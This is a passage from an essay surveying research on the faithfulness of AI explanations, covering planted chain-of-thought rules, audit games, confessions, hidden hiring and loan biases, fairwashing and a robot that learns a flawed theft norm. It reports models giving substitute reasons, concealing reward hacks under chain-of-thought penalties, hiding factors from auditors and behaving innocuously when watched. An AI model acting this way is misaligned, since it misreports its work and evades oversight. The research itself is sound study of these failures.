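
The models cited expected value, the rule of choosing the option with the best average payoff, in 92% to 100% of decisions to inspect the evidence and at least 99% of decisions to skip it. (These figures are somewhat inflated because the coding counted any rationale that made a comparison.) Yet Opus inspected the evidence 96% of the time and o3 only 48%.

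One can work out what the cited rule requires. Let *p* be the chance of a problem and *c* the cost of inspecting. Assume that a problem would sink the launch, and that the model calls off the launch if it finds one. The average payoffs are:

inspect: 100(1 − *p*) − *c*

skip: 100(1 − *p*) − 150*p*

Inspecting is therefore better when 150*p* is greater than *c*. If there is a 10% chance of a problem, inspecting is worth losing 10 points but not 30 or 60, the other deductions Tafveez used. So even when problems are very serious, a model that maximized points would skip the inspection in roughly one scenario in seven. Sonnet inspected in 98% of those scenarios. That may well be prudent, since the most serious problem was bias against a protected group, and the points may not capture all the harm. But a reader who took "expected value" to mean the stated point values would mispredict what Sonnet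 does when a serious problem is unlikely and inspecting loses many points.

Tafveez then changed one factor at a time in selected cases where a model had skipped the inspection. The ranges below cover the four models unless a row names one:

| Change | Decisions that switched to inspecting | Rationales that mentioned the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection made free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| Problem made more serious | 79–100% | 84–100% |
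| Chance of a problem raised to 70% | 30% (Sonnet) | 92–97% (Sonnet) |
| Scattered records replaced by a named report to search for | 48–80% | 20–68% |

The models reported cost and seriousness well. The evidence that they gave probability false emphasis is weaker than the percentages make it look. Tafveez reads it as false emphasis because Sonnet nearly always mentioned the higher probability and usually did not act on it. But the models mostly skipped inspections when the possible problem was minor, and a 70% chance of a mislabeled setting is no reason to spend 60 points looking for it. A rationale that gave exactly this reason would count as mentioning the probability.

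The last row is harder to explain away. Telling the model that a named report may exist gives it no information about how likely or serious a problem is, but doing so changed about half to four fifths of these decisions, and the rationale often didn't mention it. Tafveez cautions that a number is easier to name than a phrasing. Tafveez also used only 25 such cases per model and chose them because they were close calls. Across all scenarios, the phrasing made no difference in at least 74% of matched cases.

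### A rule planted in the chain of thought

In these experiments, researchers have to infer what moved the model. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) supplied the reason themselves in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three openly available reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which included Einstein over 99% of the time. They then put a rule against mentioning Einstein at the start of the model's chain of thought and let the model continue as if it had written the rule itself. The rule came with either an extreme reason (the model hates humans, and Einstein was human) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups have co-opted his name).

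Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. They did this for 50 lists, with 100 samples of each list for every model and type of reason:

| Model | Still listed the item: extreme reason | Still listed the item: plausible reason | Admitted the reason: extreme | Admitted the reason: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
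| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

Instead of the planted rule, the models typically cited a more respectable one, such as giving priority to scientists who, like Einstein, did most of their work in the 20th century. All three models disclosed the plausible reason much more often than the extreme one, so their explanations were less reliable about the reason an overseer would most want to know. Hao and colleagues also report that internal patterns associated with deception and flattery were strongly active while the models produced the substitute rules. American judges likewise cited precedent and never the defendant's character, but this evidence doesn't show that models and judges omit things for the same reason.

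Some of the admission rates may be too low, because some follow-up questions apparently went to models that had already listed the item. There were 30,000 follow-up questions, the same as the total number of samples with a planted rule. Leaving out the unnecessary questions could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate from 35% to at most 63%, but its rate for the extreme reason would rise only from 5% to 7%.

The setting is also artificial, since a model's reasoning doesn't normally contain text expressing hatred of humanity that someone else inserted. When the researchers put a similar rule in the user's message instead, the model openly attributed the omission to the user's request. Still, the experiment gives a practical reason to prefer the chain of thought to an explanation given afterwards, because the planted rule changed most of the answers and was visible in the chain of thought.

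### Reasons written to fit a decision

Developers sometimes separate decisions from reasons on purpose. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, simulated groups of twelve security monitors, all run by a small Llama model, that decide whether to escalate or dismiss an alert. To get exact probabilities, their program reads how likely the model is to output each of the two labels. It then draws one label at random in those proportions. If the model's one-sentence rationale contradicts the drawn label, the program discards the rationale. If other agents will see the rationale, the program has the model write a new one that fits the label.

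Suppose the model gives dismissal a probability of 0.6 and the draw is "escalate". The agent will then argue for escalating, although an identical agent with a different draw would have argued for dismissal. Drawing decisions this way is reasonable for studying group behavior, and Magistrali and Shani don't offer the rationales as evidence of why an agent acted.

But the rationales do affect other agents' decisions. In one scenario, planted agents that always dismissed the alert raised the honest agents' dismissals by about 21 percentage points when the honest agents could see only each other's actions. When they could also read each other's rationales, the attack had almost no effect. A rationale can therefore influence later decisions even if it had no influence on the decision it came with, so an effect on the group doesn't show that each agent acted on the rationale it gave.

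### Cars that explain their driving

Some driving models take in camera images, write some reasoning, and output a path for the car to follow, so anyone can compare the stated reason with what the car does. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, examined 200 samples from Alpamayo, a leading driving model, before and after reinforcement learning had improved its driving. An annotator judged whether the reasoning fitted the scene. The path often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse, which suggests that some of the improvement did not come from the reasoning.

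Foutter and colleagues break a driving model's output into a description of the scene, a justification, a named maneuver such as "yield", and the path. A strict test of faithfulness would be to overwrite "keep lane" with "turn right" and see whether the car turns right. They considered that impractical to train on, so they check whether the parts agree at five links between them. A model that decides by way of its reasoning will pass all five checks, but they point out that a model that works out the path some other way and writes matching reasons could also pass.

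They trained a critic called Pinocchio to spot disagreements between the parts, and rewarded the driving model for avoiding them. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, the results were:

| Training | Average path error | Agreement at all five links | Path fits the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 6.12 | 28% | 43% |
| Also rewarded for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43% | 59% |
| Also rewarded for accurate paths and agreement | 4.32 | 61% | 71% |

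The reward for agreement helped a good deal and made the driving only slightly less accurate. But the path still failed to fit the stated justification in 29% of cases. Some of the improvement may also reflect the tastes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which labeled the critic's training data and then scored the final results. (It agreed with most human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the link.)

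The researchers also edited hazards, such as a falling cyclist, into 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio responded properly to the hazard in its reasoning in 18% of scenes and in its path in 32%. In 8% of scenes, it did both and the reasoning accounted for the path. If the reasoning and the path were independent, both would respond properly in about 6% of scenes. Alpamayo's rate was 5%, so the reported 1.6-fold advantage is a difference between about five scenes and three.

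In one of these scenes, a model rewarded only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for the cyclist, but it sped up. A passenger would notice that. It is harder to notice the mismatch when a car brakes for the cyclist but gives a different reason. This may also be the more common problem, since the Pinocchio-trained model's path responded to hazards more often than its reasoning did.

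### How much credit an explanation has earned

Self-explanations still have some value. Mayne and colleagues found that they help other language models predict a model's answers to similar questions, and the models in Tafveez's study did mention the costs that decided their choices.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, sets a stricter standard for language models that explain human choices. Wang separates predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it, which requires evidence that the account tracks what actually produced the decision. Someone could build a system that does the first two without the third by combining a good predictor with a model that writes fluent rationales. To be credited as an explanation, an account has to pass a test that such a system would fail.

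Wang's standard applies easily to models that explain their own decisions, and Wang notes that researchers have to test whether those explanations are faithful instead of assuming they are. Mayne and colleagues ran such a test when they swapped explanations between models, because an explanation from another model could only be narration. About a tenth of the predictive benefit disappeared in the swap, and by Wang's standard only that part is evidence that models know something particular about their own decisions.

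The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an owner who wants a forecast can use all of the benefit, including the part that any competent narrator could supply. Someone who wants to know whether a particular rule was at work needs the cases Wang asks for, where that rule and its closest rivals lead to different choices. The scenarios with a serious but unlikely problem and an expensive inspection are such cases, and "expected value" described Sonnet's rule poorly in them.

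### Punishing what a model writes

Developers may be tempted to penalize a model for stating reasons that reveal bad behavior. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google did this by accident. A penalty for reward hacks (shortcuts that score well on a task without doing it properly) was also applied to a model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning,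 the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the increase in unmentioned hacks.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored the model by searching its reasoning for talk of hacking would have found fewer hacks at the end, even though the total had risen.

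Guan and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2024. When they rewarded OpenAI's models for complying with policy, they hid the chain of thought from the model that scored the answers, to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning. The same caution applies to rewarding a model for citing the right rule. The model learns to write the citation, but whether it also learns to follow the rule depends on what else the training rewards.

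### Who checks the report

An alternative is to reward accurate reports, but that requires checking them. Each check costs money because it means running the model again with something changed. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an auditor can afford to check only some of the factors.

In one example, a model chooses between two job candidates and then reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each factor influenced the choice. The auditor replaces a factor a few times and counts how often the choice changes. Replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" never changes the choice, so the true influence of identity is 0. Removing the requirement that the employee be punctual reverses the choice, so the true influence of punctuality is 1.

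The model loses points according to the square of the gap between its report and the auditor's measurement. If the model reports *p*, the true influence is Δ, and the auditor makes *n* replacements, the average loss for a factor that the auditor checks is

(*p* − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/*n*

An honest report makes the first term zero. The second term comes from chance variation in a small sample, so honesty can't remove it. For a factor that changes the choice half the time, even a perfectly honest model loses 0.083 points on average with three replacements. This isn't a problem if the auditor picks factors without regard to the report, because this loss is then the same whatever the model reports.

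But an auditor with a small budget will naturally want to check the factors that the model calls important. In that case a model can avoid the loss by reporting an influence of zero, because nobody will check. (In the hiring example itself, the influences are exactly 0 or 1, so the second term vanishes and an honest model loses nothing. The temptation arises with factors that matter only some of the time.)

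Zhang and colleagues calculated the best strategy for an agent that only maximizes its score. When the auditor chose which factors to check based on the agent's reports, the agent reported 36.9% of the factors as having no influence when they had some. With a bonus for each reported factor, the agent instead claimed an influence of about 0.39 for factors that had none. About 98% of its reports were truthful if the auditor spread 10% of the budget over all the factors regardless of the report.

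That agent was a calculation, not a language model, but the researchers also tested five language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. When the prompt listed the payoff for each possible report, the models nearly always chose the report with the higher payoff, whether that meant hiding factors or telling the truth. They adapted much less when the prompt only described the audit rule. So the study gives little reason to think that today's models scheme against their auditors unprompted. Training could still produce the same behavior, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, and a model can learn to leave factors out without working out why that raises its score.

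Someone who audits only the rules an agent cites will miss the one it left out. In the public housing case, the omitted rule was the one that kept the family from getting a home.

### Confessions

OpenAI has tried to encourage honesty by rewarding it separately. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgment calls. Another model scores the confession for honesty alone. Nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it broke a rule.

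In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model doesn't manage this, but it labels each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" as if it had. In its confession, it reports that it missed the word counts.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it 4.4% of the time. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all answers, not of violations. If half of the answers broke an instruction, the model left about 9% of its violations unconfessed, or 44% if a tenth did. OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

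A more encouraging result came from an experiment in which a weak, easily exploited model scored both the main answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to game the scoring in its main answers, and their true accuracy fell, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy a judge. The company calls the work a proof of concept, and the experiments were small.

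Confessions also avoid the mistake in Google's accidental run, because the model isn't penalized for admitting to a shortcut. But a confession is narrower than a justification that cites a rule. It reports whether the answer complied with a rule, which someone can check against the answer itself, and a model can comply with a rule that had no part in its decision. For example, the robot that learned to keep live security tags away from doors could truthfully report, after every trip to a shop with tags, that it had a rule against taking unpaid goods and had not broken it.

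## Whether an unfaithful justification can hide a mistaken norm

Suppose that people teach the shopping robot its rule against theft by example. They show it shoppers who pay and leave, and others who walk out with unpaid goods and get into trouble. All of this happens during opening hours, so staff are present in every demonstration. The robot's learning method is cautious and forbids only what all the bad examples have in common. People meant it to learn, for any item *o*, the norm

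**G** ¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*))

but what it learned was

**G** ¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*) ∧ staff)

where "staff" is true whenever a member of staff is in the shop. In words, the robot must not leave with unpaid goods while staff are present. Any trajectory that satisfies the intended norm also satisfies this one, but the learned norm allows the robot to walk out of an unattended shop with a watch.

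As before, the robot has money for one item, and its norm against theft ranks above its errand of bringing everything home. These are the violations it counts under the learned norm:

| Trajectory | Thefts, staff present | Thefts, no staff | Missing items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one item, leave with it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Buy one item, take the other unpaid, leave | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Take both unpaid, leave | 2 | 0 | 0 |

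When staff are present, the robot pays for what it takes. In an unattended shop it steals, and if it prefers shorter trajectories, it doesn't pay for anything.

Suppose the robot comes home from a staffed shop with the glasses, and the owner asks what rules it follows. The system that Kasenberg and colleagues built answers from the formulas it plans with. Its language component can handle "always" or "eventually" followed by a list of conditions, and the learned norm fits that form. The robot would therefore say that, while staff are present, it must not leave the store with anything it has not bought. A text generator that cites the intended rule after the fact would leave out the part about staff. The owner's receipt is consistent with both statements, but only the mention of staff lets the owner discover that the robot learned the wrong norm before it has stolen anything.

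An owner who hears about the staff condition can correct the robot on the spot by telling it never to leave with unpaid goods. If the owner hears the post-hoc citation instead, the robot seems to have that rule already, so the owner has no reason to correct it. In that case the owner couldn't delete the learned norm either, because users must specify exactly which norm to remove.

### Catching the error by watching

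An owner who ignores justifications and only watches the robot may eventually see it steal. As with the market stalls, the chance of missing the difference in *n* independent situations is (1 − *d*)ⁿ, where *d* is the share of situations in which the two norms lead to different actions. A 95% chance of seeing at least one such situation therefore requires

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *d*)

| Share of situations in which the norms differ | Observations needed |
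|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one situation in a hundred involves an unattended shop, an owner who sends the robot out once a week needs nearly six years.

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the owner samples independently from all the situations the robot will face. If the owner only sends the robot out on Saturday mornings, when shops are staffed, no number of trips will include an unattended shop. If the owner goes along to observe, the robot might mistake them for staff and behave well whenever someone is checking. The owner also has to recognize a theft, and a robot carrying a watch out the door looks the same whether or not it has paid.

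By comparison, asking one question after one ordinary trip takes very little effort, but the answer must be faithful and complete to reveal a mistaken norm. An explanation can hide the mistake in three ways. The explainer may cite the rule people expect, or it may pick the most acceptable of several rules that fit the behavior. The agent may also cite its own rule accurately but have learned the wrong meaning for a word in it.

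### Citing the rule people expect

Hiring and lending are good places to look for models citing the expected rule, because the respectable reasons for a decision are well known. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job candidates. They used real resumes and changed the names to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

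In simple tests, these instructions worked and the models showed little bias. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The models favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning. The clearest evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 4, whose decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender on 63 resumes without its reasoning ever acknowledging either factor.

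Karvonen and Marks also found the directions that track race and gender in some open models' internal activations, and shifted the activations along those directions to a neutral midpoint. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case, which is good evidence that the decisions had depended on those attributes.

They knew in advance which factors to look for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search:

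1. They sort applications into ten groups of similar ones and show three from each group to a language model, which suggests factors that might matter. It doesn't see any decisions.
2. For each factor, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that emphasizes the factor and one that removes it. A quality check discards factors whose versions also differ in other ways, which eliminated 42% of them.
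3. The model under test decides both versions. If the factor has no effect, the decision should flip in one direction about as often as in the other, so the researchers test whether one direction is significantly more common.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning behind the flipped decisions. If it finds the factor cited as a reason in more than 30% of them, the researchers don't count the factor as hidden.

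They applied this to job interviews, loans and university admissions, with seven models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude rejected one, citing too much debt relative to income, and approved the other, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same ratio. It did not give religion as a reason for either decision.

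Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. A bank that read this reasoning would conclude that Claude judged applicants by their finances. The rule Claude followed seems closer to judging them by their finances and, in close cases, also by their religion.

The 3.7-point difference is an average, like the gap between the American judges' rulings, so it doesn't show which applicants got loans because of their religion. Some decisions may have changed by chance.

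To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in a model through its instructions. When they told the model to keep the bias out of its reasoning, the search found 34 of the 40 planted biases. When they told the model to state the bias openly, the search never reported it as hidden. The search also found factors that few auditors would have thought to list. Two of the models favored loan applications written in a formal tone, and one favored job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages.

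A weakness of the fourth step is that it counts dismissing a factor as citing it. The researchers found few hidden factors in Grok 4.1 Fast, partly because it often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, sometimes only to call them irrelevant to the loan. If a background did affect one of those decisions, calling it irrelevant was worse than not mentioning it, but the search would treat this as disclosure.

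### Picking the most acceptable rule that fits

After a year of trips to staffed shops, the intended norm and the learned norm both fit everything the robot has done. An explainer that fits a rule to this record must choose between them on other grounds. Even if everyone involved is honest, it will choose the intended norm if its developers prefer short rules or rules that human raters approve of, because that norm is shorter and sounds better.

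A company that wants to look good can also choose its explanation deliberately. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) introduced that term for promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical value. One of their models predicted who earns more than $50,000 a year, and its rate of positive predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. They found a readable list of rules that agreed with 90.8% of its predictions but had a gap of only 5.8 points. They also explained the individual decisions for 2,634 rejected women, in each case with rules that gave the same decision and showed no gap between men and women with similar records.

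Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that testing such an explanation on new people usually fails to expose it. On four datasets, they produced explanations that were less than half as unfair as the model. These explanations agreed with the model on more than 90% of cases in three datasets and more than 81% in the fourth, and they did about as well on people whose data had not been used to produce them. Many also fitted other models trained on the same data, so a company could keep using an explanation after replacing the model. The researchers conclude that fidelity (how often an explanation agrees with the model) is a misleading measure of an explanation's quality when used alone.

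These experiments show what a dishonest company could do, but they don't measure how often companies do it. They also apply mainly to auditors who rely on the explanation. An auditor who had the income model's predictions could count them by sex and find the 13-point gap without relying on an explanation.

An explanation can conceal a model's real rule even if it is true. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender, Bob, whose model weighs income, gender and years of work. He tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have been approved with €10,000 more in income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan. But she would also have been approved the first time if she had been a man. Bob had said that he preferred explanations with the fewest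 changes, but he withheld this one, which needed only one change, because it would have revealed that gender mattered.

Hinns and colleagues then tried to catch this kind of selection using real data and full access to the lender's stated procedure. The lender claimed to report the explanation with the fewest changes but avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor could find nothing wrong in the first 10 cases, but an explanation with fewer changes existed in 8 of the first 100. At that rate, an auditor who checks 10 random cases has a 43% chance of finding no such case, and would need to check 36 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

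A lender can make detection harder by choosing the criterion for selecting an explanation after seeing the explanations. In another example from Hinns and colleagues, the explanation with the fewest changes alters the applicant's gender, while the one with the smallest overall change, by a standard measure of distance, does not. Either criterion would be reasonable if the lender had committed to it in advance. They therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures rather than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

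### The right rule with a wrong predicate

A planner that computes justifications from its own rules and weights avoids both problems. But it can still hide a mistaken norm if it has learned the wrong meaning for one of its predicates.

Suppose the designers give the robot exactly the intended formula but let it learn from the demonstrations when an item counts as bought. Since staff were always present, the demonstrations leave open what counts as bought when they aren't. The robot ends up with a predicate, bought′, that is true of an item if the robot has paid for it or if no staff are present:

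bought′(*o*) = bought(*o*) ∨ ¬staff

An item now counts as not bought only if it is unpaid and staff are present. Using this predicate in the intended formula therefore gives

**G** ¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought′(*o*)) = **G** ¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*) ∧ staff)

which is the mistaken norm again. The robot will steal in exactly the same shops as before. But when the owner asks about its rules, it will say that it must not leave the store with anything it has not bought. This is a faithful report of the formula the planner used, and it is also word for word what the owner hoped to hear. Repeating the rule to the robot won't help, because the new norm will use the same faulty predicate.

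*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) surveys errors of this kind, which researchers call reasoning shortcuts. They affect systems that use a neural network to recognize concepts and then apply written rules to those concepts. In one example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. It has to learn to recognize both from feedback only on whether stopping was correct, so it can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still stop every time it should. If it confuses them, it will explain a stop for a pedestrian by saying there was a red light.

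The confusion becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with different rules. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. If its network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the ambulance will drive on in an emergency even when there are people in the road.

More data won't always solve this. The robot's mistake would be fairly easy to correct, since a single demonstration of someone getting into trouble for theft in an unattended shop would contradict its predicate. But the car's rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike, so even a training set with every combination of the two wouldn't show which is which. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) describes the same problem for rules about behavior over time. An agent in a simple game has to visit a pickaxe, a door and a patch of lava in any order. The meanings of those three words can be swapped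 in five ways without changing which trajectories complete the task. The paper calls such errors "unremovable" because no observations of success and failure can rule them out.

The most direct remedy is for people to label the concepts, for example by marking which camera images show a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues warn that this is expensive and that, in the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations. Researchers therefore have good reason to look for methods that need fewer labels. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) trains agents on LTL tasks without labels for what they observe, and *Time to Reason* (2026) learns to categorize images using only whether a whole sequence complied with a rule. Agents that learn their predicates this way can cover many more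 situations, but it is harder to know what they mean by the rules they cite.

### Finding the mistake without a faithful explainer

Defenders of the predictive view can point out that most of this evidence came from testing behavior. Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect of religion by changing loan applications and comparing the decisions, and they treated the model's reasoning only as something to check. An owner could likewise find the robot's mistake without trusting anything it says about its rules.

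One way is to ask a hypothetical question, such as what the robot would have done if the staff had gone home. A planner can answer by planning again in a model of the shop with no staff. It would report that the robot would have picked up both items and left. This works even if the predicate "bought" is wrong, because the owner is asking what the robot would do, not what the rule is.

The dialogue system from Kasenberg and colleagues answers "suppose" questions about changes to the robot's norms, so someone would have to extend it to cover changes to the shop. The simulation would also have to use the robot's learned predicate for "bought". If it used the designers' definition, the simulated robot would pay even though the real one would steal. A separate text generator wouldn't help, since it would probably answer that the robot would pay.

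Test cases are more reliable than questions because they run the actual agent. Someone who suspects that the presence of staff affects the agent's decision needs only one unattended shop, rather than 299 observations, and can stock it with goods the tester is willing to lose.

Small effects in a model's decisions take much more testing to find. Arcuschin and colleagues tested each factor on 766 to 2,500 applications, using two versions of each application, though they saved about a third of the work by stopping early when the result was clear. Their search can find only factors that the language model suggests. The tests must also resemble real use, since the models that Karvonen and Marks tested looked fair until the prompts included realistic details.

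An outside tester also needs access, and *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) reports the argument that auditors must at least be able to query a model themselves. Even that may not be enough if the model can distinguish auditors from other users. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2020 demonstration in which a discriminatory model behaved innocuously when it detected an auditor's queries, and standard explanation tools reported that it was fair. The robot that steals only when staff are absent poses a similar problem for anyone who inspects it in person.

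The owner can also check the robot's behavior against the rule it cites. If the robot claims never to leave with unpaid goods, the owner can compare what it brings home with the bank statement, and a single unpaid watch disproves the claim. The owner doesn't have to guess that staff matter, because the cited rule already implies what the records should show. But the check can succeed only after the robot has stolen something, so it may take as long as watching does. The records also have to come from an independent source, because with the faulty predicate the robot's own log would list the stolen watch as bought.

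For a learned predicate, Marconato and colleagues suggest training several networks on the same task and comparing the concepts they recognize. If one network detects a pedestrian where another detects a red light, at least one of them is wrong, and the comparison requires no labeled images. However, training several networks takes several times as much compute, and agreement doesn't prove that the concepts are right, because all the networks may have learned the same mistake.

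### Recognizing the mistake

A faithful justification avoids much of this effort, but it helps only if someone notices the mistake in the norm it states. An owner who hears that the robot must not leave with unpaid goods while staff are present may take the mention of staff for a harmless detail, especially among twenty other rules. The robot learned the wrong norm because the people who taught it never thought about unattended shops, and an owner who also assumes that shops have staff won't see the mistake. Kasenberg and colleagues present their dialogues about norms as a demonstration and do not report whether people can spot a mistaken norm in them.

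Deciding what counts as a mistake can also take expertise. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any factor that systematically shifts a model's decisions, and leave users to decide which are improper. A bank might defend a preference for applicants with good English, or its lawyers might tell it that this is illegal discrimination. In university admissions, Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes wrote that an applicant's background "adds diversity value". A lawyer for an American university would probably flag that phrase, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, but an engineer checking whether the model's reasoning matched its decisions might not.
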